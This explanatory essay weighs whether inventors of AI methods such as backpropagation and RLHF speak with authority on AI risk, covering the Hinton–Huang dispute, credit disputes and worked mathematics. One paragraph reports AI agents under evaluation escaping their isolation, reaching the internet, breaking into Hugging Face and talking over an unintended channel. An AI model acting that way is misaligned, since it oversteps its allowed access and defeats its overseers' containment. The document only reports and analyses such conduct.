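# Do the creators of AI methods have special authority on the risks of AI?

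## The question and the terms it needs

Modern AI systems learn from data by methods that particular people devised. Some of those people warn that AI could kill everyone or permanently take control away from humans. Others who worked on the same methods think the fear is baseless. Journalists, legislators and ordinary readers have to decide how to weigh these opinions. Their decision depends partly on facts about AI, but also on a question about testimony, which is whether having created a method gives a person special standing to judge the dangers of the systems that other people build with it.

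The creator of a method is whoever first derived a technique for training AI, first applied it, or first made it widely usable, and these are often different people. The two techniques that matter most in the dispute are backpropagation and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Backpropagation is used on neural networks, which are programs loosely modeled on the brain and made of many simple units joined by adjustable connections. It computes how much each connection contributed to the network's error, working backwards from the output. RLHF trains a model to score well on a learned estimate of what people prefer, called the reward model.

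### Hinton, Huang and the 10 per cent

The question came up in public between August and October 2026, in an exchange between Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for his research on neural networks, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips developers use to train their largest models. On 12 August CNN's *The Lead with Jake Tapper* (2026) carried what it billed as a new warning from the "Godfather of A.I.", as the press usually calls Hinton. Hinton had for some time put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent. According to Scribner's *Enough predictions* (2026), he told CNN that month that estimates like his amount to a "wild guess", because there isn't enough evidence to calculate a precise probability.

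On 23 September the *New York Times* published a podcast in which the journalist Ezra Klein asked Huang about Hinton's estimate. Huang answered that it had no grounding in science or research. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said. Dina (2026) reports in *'Don't ship the product'* that Huang also called it irresponsible of Hinton to say such things and said the forecasters of doom had a terrible record.

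Hinton's best-known retort, that Huang has chips to sell, came before the podcast. Huang had already been dismissing extinction warnings for some days. CBS News, in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026), reported his view that they were irresponsible and had no basis in science. He had also said that there was a 0 per cent chance of AI destroying the world by 2030. NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* shows that Hinton was answering this claim when he spoke to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. In that interview, which was online by 22 September in NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet*, Hinton said that people like Huang have a large financial interest in not slowing AI down. Geo News (2026) later reported, at second hand, that Hinton had made the same point to CNN and had also said that nobody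 can accurately calculate the risk of a technology that has never existed before.

He responded to the podcast in the *Guardian* on 13 October. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said he was not predicting anything specific. Common Dreams quotes him as saying, "The point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk." Nobody would get on a bus after hearing that it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing.

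Huang's line about scientists is true, and Hinton had already conceded most of it. Neither man thinks anybody has measured this probability. They disagree about how much weight an unmeasured estimate deserves. A physician's hunch that a patient is sicker than the tests show isn't science either, but the family would be foolish to ignore it. So Huang can be right that the figure is unscientific and wrong to conclude that it should carry no weight. Hinton's remark about chips has a similar gap. If Huang's interests bias him, that is a reason to trust his 0 per cent less, but not a reason to trust Hinton's 10 per cent more.

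The bus comparison leaves out who gives the warning, which matters most. A passenger who hears the 10 per cent figure from the mechanic who inspected the bus that morning should not board. If the figure comes from the inventor of the diesel engine, who has never seen this bus or this road, it is much less clear what the passenger should do. The inventor knows something about buses that almost nobody else knows, but that may or may not be what determines whether this one crashes.

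### What the figure is a chance of

Reporters have described Hinton's figure as the chance of several different events. Scribner calls it the chance of societal collapse, Dina the chance of societal destruction, NDTV Profit the chance of catastrophic harm, and Constantin the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades. Scribner and Dina are both describing the question Klein asked Huang, so "societal" may be Klein's word rather than Hinton's.

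Hinton's own statements favour two other readings, takeover and extinction. In a 2025 interview that Fortune covered, he gave 10 to 20 per cent as the chance that AI systems will "take over", and called it a wild guess. On 9 September 2026 Victoria Derbyshire, a presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight*, asked him whether there was a greater than 10 per cent chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. He replied that nobody knows how to estimate that, but that 10 per cent seemed to him "not an unreasonable estimate", and he said yes when she repeated it back to him. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) records the exchange. He has therefore directly assented to both readings. The evidence that he meant societal collapse is weaker.

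These events aren't interchangeable. A society can collapse and leave survivors, and machines could take control without killing anyone. Extinction within ten years is also a narrower event than extinction at any time. Since each of the wider events includes the narrower one, the probabilities have to come in this order:

P(extinction within a decade) ≤ P(extinction ever) ≤ P(societal collapse)

One number fits all three only if nearly every collapse would end in extinction, and soon. Hinton has not argued for anything like that. More plausibly, he never meant the number to be precise enough to tell the three apart, which would fit his description of it to NDTV as more of a "gut feeling" than a scientific estimate. A number that imprecise is good enough for someone who only wants to know whether Hinton is worried, but not for someone who wants to adopt his belief, because that person has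 to know which proposition to believe.

### From the research to the warning

An interview of January 2025 on the American public radio station WBUR, WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong*, shows how a listener gets from a scientist's research to his warnings. The host, Meghna Chakrabarti, opens with Hinton's prizes and tells her audience that, given his position in the field, their ears will prick up at his saying that AI could destroy humanity. Then she puts the subject off. She wants to go through his research first, so that it helps listeners "take your potential predictions here with much greater seriousness". Set out in steps, the reasoning runs roughly like this:

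1. Hinton did foundational work on how neural networks learn.
2. Today's AI systems are neural networks that learn in this way.
3. Hinton says that AI may destroy humanity.
4. So the claim deserves more belief than it would if somebody else made it.

The conclusion doesn't follow without a further premise, and there are two candidates. The first is that whoever understands how these networks learn can see better than other people what the networks will end up doing. The second is that someone who was right about neural networks when nearly everyone else was wrong may have good judgement on other matters too, and so may be worth hearing. Hinton recalls in the interview that most computer scientists once thought it nonsense that a network with random connection strengths could learn anything complicated, and he adds that they were wrong. But the premise about judgement has little to do with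 having created anything, since it would apply just as well to an investor who had bet on neural networks early.

The newsletter and podcast Big Technology saw the same pattern. In 2022 its interviewer talked to Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who believed that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. Years later Hinton told the same interviewer that AI systems are "beings like us". *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI* reports that most of the audience disagreed with both men, but that far more people gave some credence to Hinton's view than to Lemoine's. Chatbots had improved a great deal in the meantime, and listeners may have been responding to that. Still, one listener attributed his own reaction to who was speaking. He wrote that Hinton was very likely wrong here, but that a willingness to make bets of this kind was what had made him Hinton.

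In a documentary described in Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton says that his reputation makes him a spokesman and that he has a duty to use it for the cause.

Hinton is one of three researchers who received the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks. He is a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto. He worked on AI at Google from 2013 and left in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. The public often credits him with backpropagation, though the credit is in dispute.

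Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, did early work on neural networks that process language. On 13 October 2026, he and Hinton joined about 400 scientists in signing a letter that, according to Constantin, calls for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack.

Yann LeCun of New York University developed convolutional networks, a design that made neural networks good at recognising images. He led AI research at Meta for many years, and he rejects the idea that AI threatens human survival.

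### Authority, deference and expertise

A person has epistemic authority on a matter when the fact that she believes something about it gives other people a strong reason to believe it too, beyond any arguments she offers. When Derbyshire asked how AI could bring about extinction, Hinton said that it could cause chaos just by talking to people, design biological viruses and carry out devastating cyberattacks. A listener can weigh those suggestions for herself, and they would be just as good if they came from an anonymous source. If Hinton has epistemic authority on the risks of AI, the fact that he is worried gives the listener a further reason to worry.

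To defer to someone is to adopt their judgement because it is theirs. Most people rightly defer to their pharmacist about drug interactions.

Preemption is a stronger idea. It holds that an authority's judgement should replace one's own reasons on the matter, not just be added to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2 per cent from her own reading, then learns that Hinton puts it at 15 per cent. If she treats him as an authority in the preemptive sense, she moves to 15 per cent and stops counting her earlier reasons. If she treats his opinion as one more piece of evidence, she has to ask how much more likely he would be to hold it if a catastrophe were coming than if it were not. If she thinks he would be three times as likely, her odds go from 1:49 to 3:49, and her new estimate is a little under 6 per cent. If she thinks he would be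 equally likely to hold that opinion either way, she stays at 2 per cent.

Contributory expertise is the skill needed to do original work in a field, not just to discuss it competently. Hinton clearly has it in the study of how neural networks learn, and Huang has not disputed that. It is much less clear which field the probability of human extinction belongs to, or whether anyone has contributory expertise in it. Epistemic trespassing is the philosophers' term for relying on competence in one field to pass judgement in another where one lacks the relevant evidence or skill. Defenders of creators can appeal to the old idea of maker's knowledge, which holds that whoever makes a thing knows it in a way that observers do not. If the idea holds for AI, a creator who talks about its risks is still speaking within his own field.

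### What exactly the creators made

Whether maker's knowledge helps depends on what the maker made. In the WBUR interview, Hinton explains that a fairly short program specifies a neural network's learning procedure, which is the rule for changing the strengths of its connections. The network has trillions of these connections, not trillions of lines of code as Chakrabarti supposes. Nobody writes down their strengths; the network gets them from the data.

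The method is the short program that trains the network. The trained model is the network that results, with its trillions of learned connection strengths. The deployed system is that model in use, with its tools, users and owner. The inventor of the diesel engine never saw it used in a bus, but an engine contains the parts its designers drew. A trained model is further removed from its method, because the people who wrote the learning rule did not choose what the network would learn.

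In July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, disclosed that models under evaluation had got around its controls, reached the internet and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. The agents were still being tested, but they had tools, a task and a computer network, so they already made up a deployed system. Hinton pointed out to NDTV that they also talked to one another over a message board that no one had meant for that purpose. Huang told Klein that the incident revealed two engineering problems: the testers had failed to isolate the agents properly, and the agents needed to be told which ways of reaching their objective were off limits. The failure of isolation is a fact about the deployed system and could not have been found by studying the learning rule.

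This report also distinguishes three kinds of risk. Technical risk is the risk that systems will not behave as their developers intend, as happened at Hugging Face. Societal risk is the risk of harms that depend on institutions and on how people use the technology. Hinton's examples in the interview reported by Știrile ProTV include mass unemployment and a huge gulf between rich and poor. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of human extinction or a permanent loss of control.

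Hinton and Huang are closer on technical risk than on catastrophe. Huang told Klein that laboratories will have to shut down if they have no way to contain their experiments. It is far from clear whose expertise counts on catastrophe, which would require both systems that go badly wrong and institutions that fail to stop them. The systems most likely to cause one may not exist yet. A leading researcher on why networks make errors could know no more than a well-read journalist about how governments would respond. Authority on one kind of risk may carry over to another, but anyone who relies on it has to show that it does.

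There are three positions on how much weight to give creators' views on AI risk. The first is that they deserve special weight because creators understand the technology from the inside. The second is that inventing a training method is the wrong kind of expertise for judging risk. The third is that creators' warnings are evidence to weigh along with other evidence, but are not authoritative. People who hold these positions disagree about whether knowledge of a method reveals how finished systems behave, whether creators agree with one another, whether they forecast better than other people, and how much the creators of earlier technologies foresaw.

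## How backpropagation works and who created it

The short program that Hinton described on WBUR has backpropagation at its core. The mathematics is first-year calculus. By 1960 an aircraft engineer was using a version of backpropagation to plan flight paths. Several people then worked it out again, mostly without knowing of one another, before Hinton and two colleagues made it famous in 1986. Anyone who gives extra weight to the opinion of "the inventor of backpropagation" therefore has to say who that is and what he learned by inventing it.

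### The algorithm

The strength of a connection is called its weight. In *Scientific American*, Hinton (1992) described the most common kind of network as having three layers of units. The input units hold the raw data, the output units hold the answer, and the hidden units sit between them. The data determine what the input units should hold, and whoever sets the task decides what the output units should hold. Training the hidden units is hard because nobody specifies what they should do.

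A training program repeats four steps:

1. Forward pass. The program puts an example into the input units and computes each later layer from the one before it, until it has an output.
2. Loss. It compares this output with the desired one and expresses the difference as a single number, the loss.
3. Backward pass. It works back from the loss through the layers and computes a gradient for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly.
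4. Update. It moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss.

Strictly speaking, backpropagation is only the backward pass, though people often use the word for the whole loop. The update step is gradient descent, a much older and more general method of making a quantity smaller.

The smallest network that shows the idea has one input unit, one hidden unit and one output unit, connected in a row by two weights. The first weight is 0.5 and the second is 2, and each unit passes on the number it receives. The input is 1, the target (the desired output) is 2, and the loss is half the square of the error. In the forward pass, the hidden unit gets 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the output unit gets 0.5 × 2 = 1. The output is too low by 1, so the loss is ½ × (1 − 2)² = 0.5.

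The backward pass starts at the output. With this loss, the rate at which the loss changes as the output rises is just the output minus the target, or −1. The minus sign means that raising the output would lower the loss. The second weight multiplies a hidden activity of 0.5, so raising that weight a little raises the output by half as much. The chain rule of calculus says that rates along a chain multiply:

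gradient of the second weight = −1 × 0.5 = −0.5

The first weight acts on the output through the hidden unit, so its chain has one more link. The output changes at a rate of 2 as the hidden unit changes, because the second weight is 2, and the hidden unit changes at a rate of 1 as the first weight changes, because the input is 1:

gradient of the first weight = −1 × 2 × 1 = −2

The program then moves each weight against its gradient. With a step size of 0.1, the first weight goes from 0.5 to 0.7 and the second from 2 to 2.05. The output becomes 0.7 × 2.05 = 1.435, and the loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.16. A second round brings the output to about 1.70 and the loss to about 0.04.

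If the program keeps going, the weights settle near 0.94 and 2.14, whose product is about 2. Other pairs would work equally well, such as 1 and 2, or 4 and 0.5. If the weights had started at 2 and 0.5 instead of 0.5 and 2, they would have settled near 2.14 and 0.94. The programmer chooses the loss, the step size and the starting weights, but doesn't directly choose the final weights. With two weights, anyone can see afterwards why the network gives its answer, but this is far from true with trillions.

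The calculation runs backwards because that greatly reduces the computation needed. Both gradients in the example use the same −1, and in a deeper network each layer can reuse what the program has already computed for the layer above. The alternative is to change one weight slightly, run the network again and see whether the loss has changed, but a network with a trillion weights would then need a trillion runs for a single update. According to Serious Science, the computation in backpropagation's backward pass grows in proportion to the number of weights, as it does in the forward pass.

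The example leaves out one thing that real networks need. If units only pass numbers on, two weights in a row do nothing that a single weight equal to their product couldn't do, and the hidden layer is pointless. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, therefore gave each unit a smooth, S-shaped response. Unit j adds up the outputs yᵢ of the units below it, each multiplied by its weight wⱼᵢ, to get a total input xⱼ. Its own output is then

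yⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−xⱼ))

Going backwards, the program has to carry the error signal through this curve, whose slope is yⱼ(1 − yⱼ). Writing E for the loss and ∂E/∂x for the rate at which it changes with x, that gives

∂E/∂xⱼ = ∂E/∂yⱼ × yⱼ(1 − yⱼ)

The gradient of a weight is this signal times the activity that came in along the connection:

∂E/∂wⱼᵢ = ∂E/∂xⱼ × yᵢ

A unit lower down usually feeds several units above it, so its own error signal is a sum over all of them:

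∂E/∂yᵢ = Σⱼ ∂E/∂xⱼ × wⱼᵢ

The program repeats these three calculations for each layer until it reaches the input.

The exact curve doesn't matter much, but it has to be smooth. Most early networks had units that were either on or off, because researchers thought of neurons as cells that either fire or don't. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams pointed out in a longer report the year before, *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1985), that the method fails on such units because the slope is infinite at the threshold and zero everywhere else, which leaves no usable signal to send back. Bernard Widrow, who built learning machines with on-off units in the early 1960s, later recalled that his group had tried and failed to find a way to train two layers of them at once.

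### From flight paths to neural networks

Henry Kelley, an engineer at Grumman Aircraft, published "Gradient Theory of Optimal Flight Paths" in 1960. He wanted to choose an aircraft's controls at every moment of a flight to get the best result at the end. Changing the controls early on alters everything afterwards, much as changing a weight in an early layer alters every later layer. His method worked back from the end of the path to find which changes would help. *Method of Gradients* (Kelley, 1962) described the technique at greater length, both as a continuous descent and as a series of steps. Arthur Bryson published closely related work in 1961. Both men worked in control theory, the study of how to steer a system towards a goal, and neither was trying to make a machine learn.

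In *Who invented backpropagation?* (2014), Jürgen Schmidhuber, the scientific director of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, traces what happened next. He says he looked at the original papers from the 1960s and 1970s and talked to the pioneers. He has long quarreled with Hinton over credit, so he isn't a neutral historian. But the main entries in his chronology hold up, and the committee that gave Hinton a Nobel Prize cites two of the same works as precursors.

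In 1962 Stuart Dreyfus simplified the derivation by using only the chain rule, as in the two-weight example. Kelley and Bryson had used the calculus of variations, a branch of mathematics for finding best paths. According to Schmidhuber, the methods of this period still carried derivatives back one stage at a time as full matrices. They didn't take advantage of missing connections or deal explicitly with connections that skip a stage, though he allows that these refinements may have seemed obvious to the researchers. His *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* adds that by 1973 Dreyfus was using the gradients to adjust the weights of controllers.

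Shun-ichi Amari's claim is harder to judge. Schmidhuber lists Amari's 1967 paper among the works that discussed reducing errors by gradient descent in systems related to neural networks. Stephen Grossberg, who began researching neural networks in 1957, goes further in *The Nobel Prizes in Physics to Hopfield and Hinton* and counts Amari among those who developed backpropagation itself. Rumelhart was willing to believe that Amari had the idea first, but said in a 1995 interview that Amari hadn't done anything with it.

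Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis, written in Finnish at the University of Helsinki, contains the method in its modern form, with computer code. He was studying rounding errors rather than learning. Computers round numbers at every step of a long calculation, and he wanted to know how much each rounding contributed to the error in the final result. Backpropagation answers the same question about the weights in a neural network. Linnainmaa's method, which mathematicians call the reverse mode of automatic differentiation, works for any chain or web of calculations, however sparse the connections. He published it in a journal in 1976, still without mentioning neural networks.

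Paul Werbos made that connection. In his 1974 Harvard doctoral thesis, he used the method to fit a model that forecast nationalism and political assimilation, and he included what Schmidhuber calls a preliminary discussion of neural networks. By Werbos's account, his committee had earlier rejected a write-up about training networks with several layers because it would work but was too simple for a Harvard doctorate. He described an application to neural networks in a 1981 paper, published in 1982. Schmidhuber knows of no earlier application of the efficient method to neural networks.

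David Parker and Yann LeCun each developed a version of backpropagation in 1985, though Grossberg dates Parker's to 1982. Parker called his "learning-logic". Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged both men in their 1985 report, describing Parker's derivation as independent and LeCun's scheme as roughly similar to their own.

David Rumelhart, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, independently found the method in 1982 when he asked how to extend a simple rule for training networks without hidden units to networks with more layers. Hinton later recalled that when Rumelhart told him about it, he explained why it wouldn't work. He expected it to get stuck in a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change can improve even though much better settings exist. Hinton went back to a method of his own, the Boltzmann machine, and returned to backpropagation only after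 failing for more than a year to make Boltzmann machines train well. The 1985 report he wrote with Rumelhart and Ronald Williams gave as its major empirical contribution the finding that local minima are not a serious problem for backpropagation.

Hinton understood the algorithm when he dismissed it. His objection was mathematically sound, since gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find the best weights, but he was wrong about what would happen in practice. He and Rumelhart discovered this by running networks. His error concerned tiny networks in the early 1980s and is weak evidence of his judgement on other matters forty years later. But it is an early case of someone knowing the method and still being unable to tell from the equations what it would do.

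### What the 1986 paper claimed

In the four-page *Nature* paper that made backpropagation famous, Rumelhart and colleagues claimed that a general and fairly simple procedure could make a network construct its own internal representations, meaning that its hidden units would come to stand for useful features of the task. They backed the claim with two demonstrations.

One network had to detect whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical about its middle. No single input carries any information about symmetry, so a network without hidden units can't do the task. After 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns, the network had learned a solution that nobody had programmed, using just two hidden units. For each hidden unit, the weights on one side of the middle were equal in size and opposite in sign to those on the other, and the weights on each side were in the ratio 1:2:4. Each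 of the eight possible half-patterns therefore produced a different total, which only its mirror image could cancel.

The other network learned the relationships in two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian. The trees gave 104 facts of the form "this person has that person as an aunt". Rumelhart and colleagues trained the network on 100 of them, and it then completed the remaining four correctly. Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input showed anyone's nationality or age. Yet one hidden unit learned to encode mainly whether a person was English or Italian, another encoded the person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. From the layer sizes the researchers give, the network had 576 connections between units, few enough for them to print a large share of the weights as black and white rectangles and see what the units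 were doing.

"Learning representations by back-propagating errors" acknowledges that gradient descent might not find the best weights, but reports that networks very rarely got stuck in poor solutions and that adding a few connections usually fixed the problem. The paper largely addresses a question about minds. It says that the procedure as it stood was "not a plausible model of learning in brains", and closes by suggesting that researchers look for something more biologically realistic.

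"Learning representations by back-propagating errors" doesn't discuss applications, misuse, social effects or what might happen if someone built a much larger network. Nobody would expect a four-page letter about a network of 576 connections to cover these subjects, and their absence isn't evidence of what the three men thought in private. But it matters for the argument from authority, because neither the equations nor the experiments of 1986 contain a finding about danger that Hinton could now be passing on. If he has grounds for his warnings, they must come from something else, most likely from what he has seen and thought about since.

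### Schmidhuber's charge and Hinton's reply

The 1986 paper has only four references: two books from the 1960s about early networks, LeCun's paper, and the authors' own longer report. It mentions Parker in the text but does not cite or mention Kelley, Bryson, Dreyfus, Amari, Linnainmaa or Werbos.

Schmidhuber has objected to this for years. In 2015 he criticised a review article in *Nature* in which LeCun, Bengio and Hinton cited their own papers on backpropagation, and a few others, but not its inventors. The dispute resumed in April 2020, after Hinton won the Honda Prize and its organisers credited him with creating backpropagation. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* reports that Schmidhuber published a 6,300-word critique listing six false or misleading attributions. He accepted that Hinton had made significant contributions, but argued that Hinton's best-known papers omitted essential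 earlier work and that this might explain some of the organisers' mistakes.

Hinton replied on Reddit, "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation." He said that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields, and that he and his co-authors had failed to cite some earlier inventors because they didn't know the history when they first published. He did claim to have shown clearly that backpropagation could learn interesting internal representations, and he thought this was what made it popular. Analytics India Magazine's *Geoff Hinton Agrees That He Didn't Invent Backpropagation* also records him saying that he had spent a lot of time correcting journalists about this and felt he had got too much credit. Hinton also attacked Schmidhuber's conduct, and Schmidhuber answered that personal attacks did nothing to challenge his facts.

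Schmidhuber and Hinton hardly disagree on the facts. Schmidhuber is right that others had the method first and that the 1986 paper left most of them out, and Hinton admits both. Schmidhuber has written that the 1986 paper "significantly contributed to the popularisation" of the method for neural networks, which is close to what Hinton claims for himself. They still disagree about how much the demonstration was worth and whether an admission made decades later repairs the omission. Schmidhuber's stated rule is that inventors should get credit for inventing a method, popularisers should get credit for popularising it, and anyone who reinvents it must say so once they find out. Hinton's 2020 reply looks like a fair but late settlement by that rule.

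### What the Nobel Prize rewarded

The same argument arose over the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024. Wadhwa (2024), in *The controversy surrounding AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize misses the point*, reports that Schmidhuber and other critics complained that the prize overlooked Werbos and Amari. Grossberg wrote that Hopfield and Hinton had received the prizes for models they did not discover. In Hinton's case he meant backpropagation, and he said that Amari, Werbos and Parker came earlier. Grossberg is no more neutral than Schmidhuber, since he says that he published Hopfield's model first, and he also promotes a rival theory of learning.

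On backpropagation, though, the critics were disputing a claim that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences hadn't quite made. The official citation is for "foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". Its press release, *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024), credits Hinton with inventing the Boltzmann machine and doesn't mention backpropagation.

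The Boltzmann machine is a different method, based on statistical physics. It assigns a probability to every possible state of a network, and training adjusts the weights until the network produces patterns like those in the data. The Nobel Committee for Physics' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) calls it theoretically interesting but at first of limited practical use. In the 2000s Hinton found a much faster way to train a simplified version and used it to prepare deep networks one layer at a time, which backpropagation could then fine-tune. The committee considers this a milestone toward deep learning but adds that other methods later replaced it for preparing networks. Schmidhuber maintains that the step was irrelevant to the current boom.

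In its longer document, the committee writes that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams "reinvented" backpropagation, which others had already applied to related problems, and it cites Werbos's 1982 paper and Linnainmaa's thesis. It considers the reinvention less important than their demonstration that networks with a hidden layer could learn tasks that are impossible without one, and their explanation of what the hidden units were doing.

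The prize that presenters mention before asking Hinton about extinction honours him mainly for something other than the method the public knows him for. It is good evidence that he is an exceptional scientist, but weaker evidence that he has special insight into present-day systems, because the committee itself says other methods can now replace the one it singled out.

Wadhwa thinks the critics care too much about who was first. He argues that what matters is who refines an idea, scales it up and puts it to use, as Steve Jobs did with the smartphone and Elon Musk with the electric car. This argument favors Hinton over Werbos. It also implies, though Wadhwa doesn't take it this far, that much of the credit for today's AI belongs to the engineers and companies that turned small networks into huge ones, and some of it to Jensen Huang, who sells them the chips.

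### Which creator?

Who created backpropagation depends on what "creator" means. The candidates for first deriving the method are Kelley, Bryson and Dreyfus, or Linnainmaa if only the efficient modern form counts. Werbos is the best candidate for first using it in neural networks, though Amari has a case. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams have the strongest claim to making it widely usable and persuading other researchers to adopt it, followed closely by LeCun and Parker. The University of Washington's *History of Neural Networks Research*, a timeline for students, lists Werbos and Parker together with Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986).

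The distinction matters because these people learned different things from their work. Whoever derived the method first has the strongest claim to be called its inventor, but that derivation has the weakest connection with AI risk. Kelley knew a great deal about aircraft. The selected papers listed in Cliff's (1989) obituary of him include work on flutter, flight performance and optimal flight paths. Linnainmaa knew how rounding errors build up. Neither man's derivation depends on how a network trained on human writing would behave, and neither had such a network to study. If deriving the method were enough to give someone authority on the dangers of AI, reporters would have been asking Linnainmaa about them for years. They haven't, which suggests that even people who introduce Hinton as the inventor aren't relying on the derivation.

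Applying the method to neural networks is a little more relevant to the risks of AI. Werbos had to see that a general technique for computing derivatives could make a network learn, which is an insight about learning as well as calculus. But it still concerns what is possible in principle, and he had no large trained network to study.

If any work on backpropagation gave its creators insight into the risks of AI, it should be the 1986 demonstration that hidden units learn useful features. To show this, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had to train networks, look inside them and work out what the weights had come to mean. That gave them experience of trained models, which are what people worry about, as well as the training procedure. This demonstration is also the contribution that Hinton claims for himself.

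Even so, the invention of backpropagation doesn't clearly give Hinton special authority. He shared the work with two co-authors, and he says Rumelhart invented the method. LeCun has nearly as good a claim to credit for it, and he thinks the fear of extinction is baseless. So many people found the method independently that it was probably within reach of anyone with the right mathematics and the right problem, which makes finding it weaker evidence that any one of them had more insight than others.

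Hinton kept working on neural networks for decades, and he has seen far more trained networks than the two he described in *Nature*. That experience is a good reason to listen to him, but a researcher who had spent the same decades examining trained networks without inventing anything would have just as strong a claim to be heard.

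## How reinforcement learning from human feedback works and who created it

Backpropagation can lower any loss, but a programmer has to write the loss down first. That was easy for the two-weight network, because the target was 2. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a graceful backflip, but most people can tell which of two answers or two backflips is better. RLHF turns these judgements into a number that a computer can train against. Like backpropagation, RLHF has several creators. The best known of them presented it from the start as a step towards safe AI, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had not done with backpropagation.

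Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that chooses actions, by trial and error. The agent receives a numerical reward for what it does, and training makes it more likely to choose actions that lead to high reward. Its way of choosing is called its policy. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but most tasks have no score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave the example of a robot that has to clean a table. A programmer could write a simple formula that roughly describes a clean table in terms of the robot's sensors, but the robot may well learn to satisfy the formula while leaving the table dirty.

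### From comparisons to a trained model

The developers of a chatbot begin with a language model, a network that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. They often train it further on good answers that people have written. RLHF then has three stages:

1. Comparisons. The model gives two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices.
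2. Reward model. They train a second network to give every answer a score, so that the answers people preferred come out higher.
3. Policy. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to raise the scores. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started.

The second stage needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If answer A has reward r_A and answer B has reward r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

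P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

Suppose the reward model gives A a reward of 1.2 and B a reward of 0.2. Then e^1.2 is about 3.32 and e^0.2 is about 1.22, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 3.32 / 4.54, or 73 per cent. The prediction depends only on the gap between the rewards, so rewards of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 73 per cent. A high reward on its own therefore doesn't mean that an answer is good. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* compares this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

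The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the person actually made:

- If the person prefers A, the loss is −ln(0.73) = 0.31.
- If the person prefers B, the loss is −ln(0.27) = 1.31.

An update by backpropagation then widens the gap between A and B if the person chose A and narrows it if the person chose B. The push is 0.27 for A and 0.73 for B, so the choice to which the reward model gave the lower probability changes the model almost three times as much as the other would.

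Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless judges by assuming that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, however obvious the choice. In the example, this lowers the prediction from 73 to 71 per cent. It also means that no prediction can go above 95 per cent.

After enough comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no person has read, which is why the method is affordable. It is also why the third stage needs its penalty. The reward model has learned from answers of the kind that the starting model gives, and its scores for very different text are little better than guesses. Training that pursues the highest score can end up with text that nobody would like. Developers therefore train the language model to maximise

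reward of the answer − β × ln(p_new / p_start)

where p_new and p_start are the probabilities that the new model and the starting model give to that answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Imagine that the starting model can give only answers A and B and is equally likely to give either. With β at 1, the best policy under this formula gives A 73 per cent of the time. With β at 0.2 it gives A more than 99 per cent of the time, and with no penalty it always gives A. The developers choose β, and they choose who makes the comparisons and what instructions those people get. But RLHF puts a second trained network, the reward model, between the programmer and the result.

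### What the earlier methods lacked

Researchers had trained machines with human feedback well before 2017. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, of the University of Texas at Austin, built TAMER, a system in which a person watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval as it acts. In *TAMER* (2008), they reported that an agent trained this way could clear more than 50 lines of Tetris on average by its third game, about ten times faster than the best agents that learned by themselves.

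TAMER already contained something very like a reward model. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) explain that the agent learns to predict how much the trainer will approve of each possible action and takes the one with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up future rewards as most reinforcement learning does, because the trainer is supposed to have thought about the consequences before reacting. Knox and Stone involved people so that someone with no programming skill could teach an agent, and so that a self-driving car wouldn't learn by hitting barriers and endangering pedestrians.

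But the trainer had to watch the agent learn. An agent that learns an Atari game with a large neural network may need thousands of hours of play, and nobody will give feedback for that long. People are also inconsistent about how much approval something deserves, and Christiano and colleagues found it much easier to get consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

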